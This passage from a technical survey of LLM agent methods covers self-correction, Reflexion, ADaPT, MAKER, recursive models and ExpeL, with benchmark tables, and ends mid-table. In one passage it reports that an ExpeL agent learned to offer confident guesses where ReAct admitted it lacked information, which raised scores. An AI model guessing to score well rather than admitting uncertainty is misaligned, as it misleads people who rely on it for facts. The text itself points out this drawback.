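| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the signal, every score fell. The models could not reliably judge whether their answers were correct, so when asked to find problems, they changed right answers as well as wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from self-correction came from poor first prompts. In one earlier experiment, a model had to write a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them. Self-correction appeared to help because the feedback mentioned the missing concepts. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first answer, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

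Agents usually do get outside information, such as a compiler error or a failed command, that the model didn't have when it first acted. Huang and colleagues accept this, and recommend using external feedback such as test results or searches wherever it is available. Their criticism therefore applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA scores, but much less to ALFWorld, where the game confirms success and the rule for detecting failure doesn't use an answer key. It also doesn't apply to the code experiments, where the agent ran its own tests. The drop to 52% on Rust without tests is the same effect that Huang and colleagues measured.

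### Reasoning models

Models with built-in reasoning often check their work before they answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems, looking at everything each model wrote after first reaching a possible answer. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. The reflections made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

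These figures somewhat understate self-correction, because many first answers were already right and they leave out errors that a model catches before its first answer. Still, more checking at the end helped little.

Self-correction seems to depend a lot on how easily a model can check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers without feedback. One test was SAT, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong,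 for a net gain of about one point. Stav and colleagues did not compare reviewing an answer with sampling more answers, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors on mathematics problems, while a stronger DeepSeek model fixed only 16.7%. The paper's proposed explanation is that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. But the DeepSeek model got 94% of the 500 problems right, so it made only about 30 errors and corrected about five of them, too few to support that explanation well.

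Open-ended tasks are harder to check. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models, among them o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, invent trick questions for a psychology test without copying existing ones. After a second attempt, the average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But 85% of the second attempts that failed did so in the same way as the first attempt, compared with the 75% expected by chance. Simply telling the model to replace the failed question worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection. Reasoning models improved no more than the others.

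Training can make models much better at checking their own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to find and fix faults in its own proofs before submitting them, and that reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) credits Huang and Yang with reaching the same level in 2025 by using publicly available models to repeatedly verify and refine solutions. The general claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning is out of date, but the explanation behind it still holds. Self-correction works to the extent that something, inside or outside the model, can tell good answers from bad ones.

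### Does a reflection beat another try?

Even with a good evaluator, a reflection is only worth writing if it helps more than an ordinary retry. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reran Reflexion on HumanEval with GPT-4. It solved 87.8% of the problems for $3.90. GPT-4 alone solved 89.6% for $1.93, and with up to five plain attempts it solved 92.0% for $2.51. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the plain retries used each problem's example tests, while Reflexion wrote its own and had fewer attempts. Better tests may have mattered more than the lack of reflection. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (2025) also reports that plain chain-of-thought with retries often outperforms Reflexion.

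*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful comparison of plain retries and Reflexion on interactive tasks. Both methods started from the same first trial and had six trials in total. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method solved, with plain retries first. MiniWoB consists of short tasks on simple web pages.

| Model | MiniWoB | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 → 88.9 | 45 → 51 |
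| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 → 85.9 | 39 → 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 → 81.2 | 50 → 46 |

Reflexion originally failed on WebShop but can now help there, depending on the model. The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano is well beyond chance, while most of the other differences are small. In one shopping task, the agent's account of its first failure misled it for five more trials, while the plain agent explored a different product and succeeded on its second try.

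Bai and colleagues also repeated Reflexion's original tests with GPT-4o-mini and did not find the large advantage that Shinn and colleagues had reported. After six trials on ALFWorld, Reflexion had solved 76.1% of games and plain retries 74.6%. After five trials on HotpotQA, Reflexion had answered 49% of questions correctly and plain retries 50%. The plain agent had started at 36%, so retrying recovered 14 questions, whereas it had recovered none in the 2023 experiment.

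However, Reflexion solved 15 ALFWorld games that plain retries missed, and plain retries solved 13 that Reflexion missed. When a program hid the reflections at random before a quarter of the retries, the score rose to 81.3%. An agent that always reads its own account of a failure can get stuck on it, so it helps to retry without it sometimes. Bai and colleagues built on this by having the model divide its remaining trials among several approaches. This scheduler beat plain retries in all six settings in the table, by 1.6 to 17 points.

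Reflection helps most when the feedback identifies the defect. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents design algorithms for optimization problems, and a judge explains why it rejects a solution. After 119 failed first attempts, one retry with reflection succeeded 94 times and one fresh attempt 67 times. Fresh attempts often claimed again, without proof, that a solution was the best possible. An audit rejected 64 fresh attempts, 63 of them for this reason, but only five retries with reflection. Most of the retries with reflection that still failed had been told only that the result missed its target. The agents with reflection also saw their previous program, which may explain some of the gain.

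Showing a model its failed program can make the next attempt worse. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, showing the model its failed program with uninformative feedback lowered the share of problems solved by 6 to 7 points compared with a fresh attempt. Real error messages made no detectable difference at any size.

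*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini, a current model, to fix bugs in Python projects. A plain retry fixed 29.8%. Adding a record of the failure raised this by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the type of record, but none of the gains was statistically significant. A written lesson in the style of Reflexion did no better than the shortened transcript it summarized, and it required an extra model call. By contrast, Shinn and colleagues had found that reflections on HotpotQA added 8 points over showing the agent its last trajectory. The difference may be that newer models are better at using a transcript directly.

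Success depended far more on the bug than on the type of memory. Of the 181 failures, 63 stayed unsolved under all five conditions, and 17 were solved under all five.

### Starting over

Reflexion needs the environment to be reset before every retry. This is easy for code, since a program can restore a folder from a copy, as Ye and colleagues did. The reset also has to restore the details that the reflection mentions, because a note that the lamp is on desk 1 is useless if the next trial takes place in a different room.

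Even where a reset is possible, it discards the good work along with the bad, so an agent that fails at the last step has to repeat all the steps before it. This matters little in a game of 30 commands, but a dozen trials of a task that takes hours means a dozen full runs. Retrying also does little about accumulating errors. At 99% accuracy per step with no repairs, twelve tries without reflection raise the chance of completing a thousand steps only from one in 23,000 to about one in 1,900. The reflections would have to prevent most of the errors to make a real difference.

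An agent can reflect without a reset, but the evidence for doing so is weak. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) ran Reflexion inside a single attempt at smart-home tasks. A model checked the record after every action, and any reflection went into the same context. On 250 tasks that involved several devices, Reflexion scored within about one point of ReAct on all six models. On five of the six, both methods scored either below prompting without ReAct or barely differently from it. The algorithm may be partly at fault, because its failure signal never clears. After one bad verdict, the agent writes a new reflection after every action, even if it has already fixed the problem.

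## ADaPT: splitting a task only when it fails

A Reflexion agent that goes wrong at one step has to repeat the whole task. ADaPT, short for "as-needed decomposition and planning", splits a task only when the agent fails at it. A model breaks the failed task into a few smaller ones, which the agent attempts one at a time. If a sub-task fails too, the model splits it again.

### The algorithm

ADaPT has three parts. The executor is a ReAct agent that attempts a task and then writes either "task completed" or "task failed". The planner is a language model that splits a task into sub-tasks. The controller is an ordinary program that calls the other two:

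```
ADaPT(task, depth):
    if depth > max_depth:
        return False
    if executor(task) reports success:
        return True
    subtasks, logic = planner(task)
    results = [ADaPT(s, depth + 1) for s in subtasks]
    return logic(results)
```

The first call has a depth of 1, so ADaPT with a maximum depth of 1 is just ReAct. Prasad and colleagues set the maximum to 3 on ALFWorld and WebShop and to 4 on TextCraft.

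The planner writes three to five sub-tasks and joins them with AND or OR. AND requires every sub-task to succeed, in order, while OR requires only one success, after which the controller skips the rest (a detail the pseudocode leaves out). Plans are short because a detailed plan for an unfamiliar room would depend on guesses about where things are.

In ALFWorld, each call to the executor allows up to 20 steps. The executor works from a short record of its own sub-task that leaves out earlier attempts, so the controller has to pass along anything else the executor needs. This is the last successful action in ALFWorld and the inventory in TextCraft. Unlike a Reflexion agent, the executor gets no written account of what went wrong before.

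### Putting a clean mug on the desk

Prasad and colleagues illustrate the method with an ALFWorld task, putting a clean mug on a desk. Suppose the mug is in a cabinet.

1. The executor attempts the whole task, finds no mug and reports failure.
2. The planner writes three sub-tasks: find and take a mug, AND clean it at the sink, AND put it on the desk.
3. The executor attempts the first of these and fails again. The planner splits it into looking on the countertop, OR in the cabinets, OR in the drawers.
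4. The executor finds nothing on the countertop, then takes the mug from a cabinet. The controller skips the drawers.
5. The controller passes on the fact that the agent took the mug, and the executor cleans it and puts it on the desk without any more splitting.

The older approach, plan-and-execute, makes one plan at the start and never changes it. If the plan has "find a mug" as a single step and that step is too hard, the whole task fails. A more detailed plan could list every place to look, but the planner would have to guess which steps need that detail, because the mug might be in the first place the agent checks or the last.

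ADaPT can also reach its depth limit before a subtask is small enough for the executor to finish. One kitchen in its prompts has 13 cabinets. If all were closed, going to each one and opening it would take 26 commands, more than the executor's limit of 20 steps. With a maximum depth of 3, ADaPT could not split that search into smaller ones for the executor to try.

### Results with GPT-3.5

The main results come from GPT-3.5 models and are now mostly of historical interest. The table gives success rates in percent. "Plain retries" means trying the whole task three times (four on TextCraft) and counting the best attempt.

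| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Plan-and-execute | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| Plain retries | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

The ALFWorld and TextCraft gains are large. The WebShop result is weaker evidence. Prasad and colleagues ran each method once on only 100 instructions, so ADaPT's lead of nine instructions could be chance, and they copied Reflexion's score from another paper. A fixed plan did no better than ReAct on ALFWorld and much worse on WebShop, even though Prasad and colleagues wrote more detailed plans for that baseline.

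Some of ADaPT's advantage depended on a weak executor. The executor's standard prompt shows basic skills, such as heating an object, and complete games of only two types. When every method used ReAct's original prompts, which include examples of the same type of task, ADaPT scored 79.8% on ALFWorld and plan-and-execute scored 63.4%. The gap fell from 28 points to 16.

At the other extreme, an executor whose prompt showed only the basic skills completed 3.3% of 60 practice games, and ADaPT raised this to 41.7%. Part of that gain probably came from the planner's examples, which include plans for five of the six types of task. But the examples can't explain everything, because none of them covered placing two objects, and ADaPT still completed over four times as many of those games as ReAct.

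On TextCraft, ADaPT raised the success rate from 26.9% to 78.2% for recipes of depth 2 and from 1.8% to 38.7% for recipes of depth 3. In the tasks it completed, it split deeper recipes further, using an average of 1.9 levels for depth 2 and 2.8 for depth 3.

These percentages also clear up the size of the test set. They fit 78 recipes of depth 2 and 111 of depth 3, which together with the 11 of depth 4 make 200. ADaPT completed 61 recipes of depth 2 and 43 of depth 3. Those 104 recipes already account for its overall 52%, so it must have failed all 11 of depth 4. ReAct's scores by depth imply 23 completed tasks, or about 12%, but its score in the main table is 19%, so the two sets of ReAct results probably come from different runs.

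The comparison between ADaPT and both Reflexion and plain retries is fair on average, because Prasad and colleagues found that the three methods made a comparable number of model calls. ReAct and plan-and-execute often made fewer because they could not continue after a failure. On a hard task, though, ADaPT could make far more calls than its average. On ALFWorld, ReAct could take up to 60 steps, while each run of ADaPT's executor could take up to 20. With five sub-tasks in every plan and a maximum depth of 3, the executor could run 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 times, for a total of 620 steps.

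With later models, ADaPT has fewer failures to fix. In *Reflect before Act* (2025), ADaPT scored 99% and ReAct 80% in a rerun on TextCraft. On ALFWorld, plain ReAct with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, completes 81% of games, according to *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026). Some newer scores labelled "ADaPT" come from a different procedure. In the *Multi²* (2026) version, a planner proposes a sub-goal and an executor acts on it, and the paper doesn't mention attempting the whole task first.

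### Why plain retries gained so little

If each try had a 43.3% chance of success, independently of the others, three tries would complete

1 − (1 − 0.433)³ ≈ 82%

of the games. That is about 110 of the 134. Plain retries completed 64, only six more than ReAct did in one run.

Prasad and colleagues sampled the extra trials at a temperature of 0.7, which is high enough to produce real variation rather than repeats of the same attempt. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. At zero, a model given the same game would produce nearly the same trajectory every time.

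Part of the gap is probably due to shorter trials. ReAct's 43.3% comes from runs of up to 60 steps, whereas each retry apparently had 20. In the knife game described earlier, the ReAct agent used 16 commands and five thoughts, so a 20-step limit would have stopped it if thoughts count as steps. The scores on cleaning games are further evidence. Three retries should have done better than a single ReAct run of the same length, but the best of three completed 16 of the 31 games, while the single run completed 21.

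The other likely reason is that games differ in difficulty. If game i has its own chance of success qᵢ, the expected share completed within three tries is

1 − average of (1 − qᵢ)³,

which is never higher than the figure for independent tries at the average rate, and can be much lower. In the extreme case, the agent always completes 43.3% of the games and never completes the others, so retrying adds nothing. Games with two objects came close to this, with one success in 17 after three tries. A retry gives the agent the same long task again, so it helps with bad luck but not with a task that is too long for the agent. Splitting makes the task shorter.

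### When the executor misjudges its own work

ADaPT splits a task only if the executor reports failure. When the executor wrongly reports success, the controller moves on and nothing later corrects the mistake. A false report of failure is usually less harmful, since it only leads to unnecessary work.

On ALFWorld and TextCraft, the executor overestimated its success only slightly, because it is easy to check whether an object is in the inventory. On WebShop, its reported success rate was more than 30 points above the real one, because a product that only partly matches a request can still look right. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this stopped ADaPT from splitting tasks that needed to be split. Reflexion has the same limit because it also depends on a reliable evaluator.

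### When sub-tasks affect one another

Splitting a task works well when the sub-tasks don't affect each other, but in cooking they often do. In *ReCAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ADaPT on Robotouille, a cooking game in which the board the agent needs for cutting an onion may already have lettuce on it. In the game's harder mode, food takes time to cook, so the agent should do another job while it waits. The shortest solutions take 10 to 57 actions in the easier mode and 21 to 82 in the harder one.

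With GPT-4o, ADaPT completed 40% of the easier tasks and ReAct 38%. On the harder tasks, ADaPT completed 14% and ReAct 24%. The two methods did equally well on the first three of the ten harder recipes, ADaPT fell behind on the next five, and neither completed the last two. These scores come from researchers who wrote their own version of ADaPT to compare with a rival method, so they may understate what ADaPT can do. Still, we would expect this pattern if an executor that sees only its own sub-task misses chances to combine work.

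Their method, ReCAP, also splits tasks but keeps everything in one shared record. The model writes a full list of sub-tasks, carries out only the first, then revises the rest based on the result. After each sub-task, a program puts the remaining plan back into the prompt. ReCAP completed 70% of the easier tasks and 53% of the harder ones. In one game, the ReAct agent kept stacking an onion on the lettuce and taking it off again, while the ReCAP agent moved the lettuce to a table first. *ReAcTree* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by giving separate agents a shared memory of what they observe in the environment.

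### When a failed attempt leaves a mess

ADaPT never resets the environment, so the agent keeps useful progress, such as a mug it has already found, but also any damage from failed attempts. An ALFWorld agent can carry only one object, so if a failed attempt leaves it holding a plate, it can't pick up a mug in the next sub-task until it puts the plate down. The executor's examples partly guard against this by showing an agent that checks its inventory before using a skill.

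Splitting a task after it fails comes too late if the agent has already made an irreversible error. This risk is greatest in ADaPT's first attempt, when the executor faces the whole task with no plan. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, an agent can make such an error with the "focus" command. *MetaAct* (2026) reports that plain ReAct completed three of 60 tasks in this game. A version that keeps comparing its situation with its goal also completed three, though it earned more partial credit.

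### Splitting everything beforehand

The opposite of splitting a task only when it fails is to split it into single steps before starting. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning.

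Each model call handles one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Splitting alone would not be enough, since an agent that gets 99% of moves right would still fail early on. MAKER therefore samples several answers for every move and accepts one only when it is k votes ahead of every other answer. If each answer is correct with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the correct one wins with probability

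1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For the whole task to succeed, this has to happen at every step. At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing a million moves without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need surprisingly few extra votes per step to be reliable. Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three because their model made errors on fewer than 1% of steps.

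Voting works far better on single moves, where two samples often agree exactly, than on long sequences of, say, a hundred moves, where they rarely do. In the paper's analysis, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and MAKER discards overlong or badly formatted answers partly to bring them closer to independence. In two test runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong in both runs. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting.

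This is impressive evidence that a weak model can carry out a very long procedure, but the puzzle is unusually easy to split. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and every step has one correct answer that depends only on the current position and the previous move. A household agent can't list its steps in advance because it doesn't know where the mug is. Meyerson and colleagues leave finding a good split to future work, apart from early experiments where models split up long multiplications themselves.

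### Try first or split first?

The choice can be put as a comparison of costs. Let W be the cost of attempting the whole task, S the cost of doing it in pieces, and q the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. Trying first costs W + (1 − q)S on average. This is cheaper than S when

q > W/S,

provided that the agent notices its failures and that they do no lasting damage.

On ALFWorld with GPT-4o, ReAct cost $37.89 for the 134 games and completed 84%, while ReCAP cost $118.40 and completed 91%. The threshold is the ratio of these costs, so trying ReAct first saves money if it completes more than about 32% of the games. Using ReCAP only for ReAct's failures would cost roughly $57 in total, if the failed games were no more expensive than average. On a thousand-step task where the agent never repairs its mistakes, q is close to zero even at 99% accuracy per step. A first attempt at the whole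 task will almost certainly fail, so very long tasks need splitting from the start. ADaPT is better suited to tasks near the limit of what the agent can do.

On many real tasks, an agent can compromise by planning first and changing the plan only when something goes wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a study of well-defined data tasks in which this approach matched the accuracy of step-by-step reasoning with a third to a half as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The better approach also depends on the kind of task. In tests with GPT-4o mini, *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a plan made in advance scored 63.0% on HotpotQA, while ReAct scored 53.3%. ReAct did better on HumanEval's programming problems, scoring 89.9% to the plan's 82.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that code benefits from repeated revision.

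Splitting a task also adds work. In the mathematical model of *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), splitting helps only if an agent loses more from reading a long context than from handing work over between calls. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports results consistent with this for agents that operate Android phones. Removing the division of labour between planning, deciding and acting lowered success by 26.1 points on one set of tasks, but the division brought no significant gain on short, single-screen tasks. With small models, the handover can fail. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026), adding a separate planning stage lowered success and raised costs, partly because the planner left out required fields or put actions in the wrong place.

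### Letting the model choose the split

ADaPT's controller uses a fixed rule to decide when to split a task. Newer systems, and current products that let an agent delegate to sub-agents, leave this decision to the model. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long input outside the context window and let the model write code that reads parts of the input and calls a model on any of them. At a maximum depth of 0, the model can use code but can't make these calls. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths the called models can make calls of their own.

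The table gives scores for four tasks at each maximum depth. "Documents" requires finding and combining facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG requires classifying and counting nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries.

| Model and task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, questions about code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
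| GPT-5, documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Deeper splitting helped GPT-5 most on OOLONG-Pairs, which has the most separate pieces of work. It made Qwen3-Coder's results clearly worse on two of the four tasks. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and every extra level gave it more chances to do so. These tasks involve long inputs rather than long series of actions, and a failed call leaves the input intact, so they avoid ADaPT's problem with changed environments.

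How a model splits a task can matter as much as whether it splits it. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with recursion, and 65.6% with both recursion and hints about how to divide the problems. On the mathematics problems, recursion without hints cut its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, evidently because the model chose poor splits, while recursion with hints raised it to 32.0%.

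A small replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), found that recursion can hurt a model that doesn't need the help. Wang ran the method on 20 examples per condition. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% without recursion, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1% at depth 1, but much of that gain may come from formatting. According to Wang's notes, in an early run that scored zero, DeepSeek had found the answers but lost the marks for writing them in the wrong format. On a simple search for one phrase, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds and was always right without recursion, but at depth 2 it took 344.5 seconds and was right 70% of the time.

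Some researchers now train models to judge when to plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found that planning before every action made agents worse on long tasks, and that never planning also limited them. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, their agents planned only when they judged it useful, and reached more complex goals in the survival game Crafter. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) describes a model trained to start with a rough plan and add detail depending on the task's difficulty. Like ADaPT, both methods adjust the amount of planning to the task, but the model no longer has to fail first.

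## ExpeL: drawing general lessons from practice tasks

Unlike ReAct, Reflexion and ADaPT, ExpeL (short for "experiential learning") applies lessons from practice tasks to new ones. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the agent to a student who works through practice problems several times and then sits the exam once.

### The three stages

1. **Gathering.** A ReAct agent attempts each practice task. If it fails, it writes a reflection and retries, as in Reflexion, up to three times. A program stores every trajectory, failed or successful.
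2. **Extracting insights.** A model reads the stored trajectories and builds a list of insights. It first compares failed and successful trials of the same task, then looks for good habits shared by groups of four or eight successes on different tasks. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 for this and GPT-3.5 for the agent.
3. **Attempting new tasks.** The agent tries each new task once. Its prompt contains the full list of insights and, as few-shot examples, its own successes on the most similar practice tasks. To find these, a program turns each task description into a list of numbers (an embedding) and picks the closest matches.

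The insights are general advice, while the retrieved examples show exact commands.

### How the list changes

The list of rules starts empty. Each time the extraction model processes a pair or group of trajectories, it also receives the current list and can make up to four changes, at most one per existing rule. ADD creates a rule with an importance count of 2. UPVOTE endorses a rule and EDIT rewrites it, and both raise its count by 1. DOWNVOTE lowers the count by 1 and is meant for rules that contradict or duplicate others. When a count reaches 0, a program deletes the rule.

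Here is a made-up example of how one rule could develop.

| What the model reads | Operation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A failed search for a pan in the cabinets, and a success at the stove | ADD "Look for pans on the stove" | 2 |
| A failed search for a potato in the drawers, and a success at the fridge | EDIT to "Look for items where people usually keep or use them" | 3 |
| Eight successes, most of which began in a likely place | UPVOTE | 4 |
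| A failed search for a mug on the desks, and a success in the safe | DOWNVOTE | 3 |

ExpeL deletes a new rule only after two downvotes. Zhao and colleagues did not want one downvote to be enough, because even a successful trajectory can contain poor moves and lead to bad advice.

A weakness of the count is that the agent doesn't use the insights during practice. A vote therefore reflects only the extraction model's assessment of whether a rule fits a trajectory. The new tasks are the first test of whether following the rule helps the agent.

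### Results with GPT-3.5

The experiments date from the summer of 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. Zhao and colleagues split each benchmark in half, let the agent practise on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. The practice tasks were therefore about as similar to the test tasks as possible. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
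|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28 | 40 |
| Insights only | 36 | 50 |
| Retrieved examples only | 31 | 55 |
| ExpeL, one attempt | 39 | 59 |
| Reflexion, after three retries | 40 | 54.4 |

ExpeL did about as well in one attempt as Reflexion did in four. With three retries, ExpeL reached 64.2% on ALFWorld, a gain of seven games. The ReAct agent gained 19 games from retries, so ExpeL's practice had apparently already fixed some of the errors that retries would fix. On WebShop, ExpeL raised the average score from 66.5 to 70.1, but its success rate fell short of Reflexion's.

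The single attempt leaves out the cost of practice. If every task used all its trials, ExpeL would need 4N trials for N practice tasks plus one for each of M new tasks, while Reflexion would need 4M. ExpeL is then cheaper when

M > 4N/3,

or about 90 new games after 67 practice games. This ignores the cost of extracting insights and of the longer prompts. On HotpotQA, the average number of tokens per trajectory rose from about 1,320 with ReAct to 4,310 with ExpeL.

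### Rules and examples do different jobs

Insights helped more than retrieved examples on HotpotQA, while examples helped more on ALFWorld, where success depends on issuing the right commands in the right order. The difference was clearest in the ALFWorld task of examining an object under a lamp, where ReAct and the agent with insights alone completed no games. The agent completed 17% with retrieved examples alone and 39% with both.

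In one such game, the ReAct agent finds a mug but never picks it up. It tries to open the mug, look inside it and lift it, then sets off to find a magnifying glass. ExpeL's closest insight was to interact physically with an item instead of just thinking about examining it. This is true but leaves out the steps of taking the mug to a lamp and switching the lamp on, which an example of a past success includes. On cleaning tasks, however, ExpeL scored 87% with insights alone and 74% with examples added.

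The examples have to be similar to the new task. When ExpeL picked past successes at random, it scored 42.5% on ALFWorld, barely above ReAct. This fits Bhambri and colleagues' finding that examples from another type of task are almost useless on ALFWorld. When ExpeL picked examples that matched the agent's latest thought, it scored 48.5%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this did worse than matching them to the task because the examples kept changing during a run.

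Individual successes are hard to trace to a particular insight. In one game that requires cooling a pan, the ReAct agent searches countertops, cabinets and drawers without finding one, while the ExpeL agent starts with the stove and finds a pan on the second burner. One insight recommends almost exactly this, but the agent's prompt also included similar past games, and either could have led it to the stove.

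Some of the HotpotQA gain may also come from the agent's greater willingness to guess. One insight was that, after several failed searches, the answer might be in something the agent had already read. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the agent then tended to offer its best guess where ReAct gave up. Asked which team a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" led to victory in 1939, the ReAct agent answered that no information was available. The ExpeL agent correctly guessed the Oklahoma Sooners, because their player was the only one it had come across. HotpotQA scores a wrong answer no lower than "unknown", so guessing can only help the score, but someone relying on the agent for facts might prefer to hear that it doesn't know.

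Rules can also carry over to a different set of tasks. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 turn the rules learned from HotpotQA into a short paragraph for FEVER, the fact-checking test, which uses the same Wikipedia tools. The agent scored 70%, compared with 63% for ReAct. It scored 65% when GPT-4 wrote the paragraph without seeing any FEVER examples. The prompt also told the agent that it had to follow the paragraph. This wording was much firmer than in the other experiments and may explain part of the gain.

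### How errors get into the rules

Zhao and colleagues varied the extraction step on HotpotQA, where the full method scored 39%. Letting the extraction model read the agent's reflections as well as its trajectories cut the score to 29%, just one more correct answer than ReAct. They suggest that made-up claims in some reflections misled the extraction model.

The mug-and-lamp game from the Reflexion paper shows how this could happen. The agent's reflection drew a wrong lesson about search order but also recorded the lamp's correct location, and the location was enough for a retry in the same room. In a list of general rules, the location would be useless and only the wrong lesson would remain. Because ExpeL's insights are in the prompt for every task, a false one can affect more than a false reflection, which is used for only a few trials of one task.

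The model that extracts the insights also has to be good. When GPT-3.5 wrote them, the agent scored 32%, close to the 31% it scored with retrieved examples and no insights. It also scored 32% with rules that the researchers wrote after studying its mistakes. Many of those rules were about format, such as making only one search per step, whereas GPT-4's insights were more about search strategy.

Practice has to include the agent's own attempts at tasks, preferably with some failures. When the model extracted insights only from the human-written examples, the agent did no better than ReAct. Practising without retries helped, but retries helped more because they produce the pairs of failed and successful trials that the model compares.

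### Newer models and mixed tasks

In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents build one memory from ten very different environments, with GPT-4.1 extracting the lessons. The table shows the change from ReAct to ExpeL, in percent.

| Type of task | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household and science games | 10.6 → 44.1 | 39.0 → 35.3 | 28.1 → 55.6 |
| Tool use | 35.2 → 36.9 | 49.3 → 54.1 | 39.0 → 39.9 |
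| Search and shopping | 32.5 → 33.5 | 30.0 → 39.5 | 35.0 → 35.0 |
| Data analysis | 73.5 → 65.0 | 37.5 → 71.3 | 37.5 → 75.0 |
| Web browsing | 14.7 → 41.4 | 48.1 → 32.8 | 32.0 → 26.8 |
| Average | 28.8 → 41.9 | 41.1 → 43.9 | 34.0 → 43.3 |

ExpeL still helped on average, but on web browsing it made two of the three models worse. Qiu and colleagues argue that when a model draws lessons from an unsorted pool, trajectories from one environment add noise to the rules for another. They were promoting a rival method that sorts trajectories first, so their version of ExpeL may not be the strongest. A method that only retrieved similar trajectories, without writing any rules, did about as well as ExpeL, averaging 39.2%, 46.4% and 42.0% on the same models.

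### Rules that do not fit the case

An ExpeL agent reads every rule at every step, whether or not it applies. Some rules conflict. In the WebShop list that Zhao and colleagues print, one rule is to avoid overly specific searches and another is to put every requirement into the search, including the price. The HotpotQA list begins with advice to exhaust all possible searches, although the agent has only seven steps.

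*AutoGuide* (Fu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) attaches a description of a situation to each rule. At every step, a model describes the agent's current situation, and the prompt includes only the rules for that situation. For example, an agent on the main page of a forum site would get a rule explaining where to find the link to the list of forums. The table gives success rates in percent. ExpeL used insights but no retrieved examples in this comparison.

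| Benchmark | ReAct | ExpeL | AutoGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
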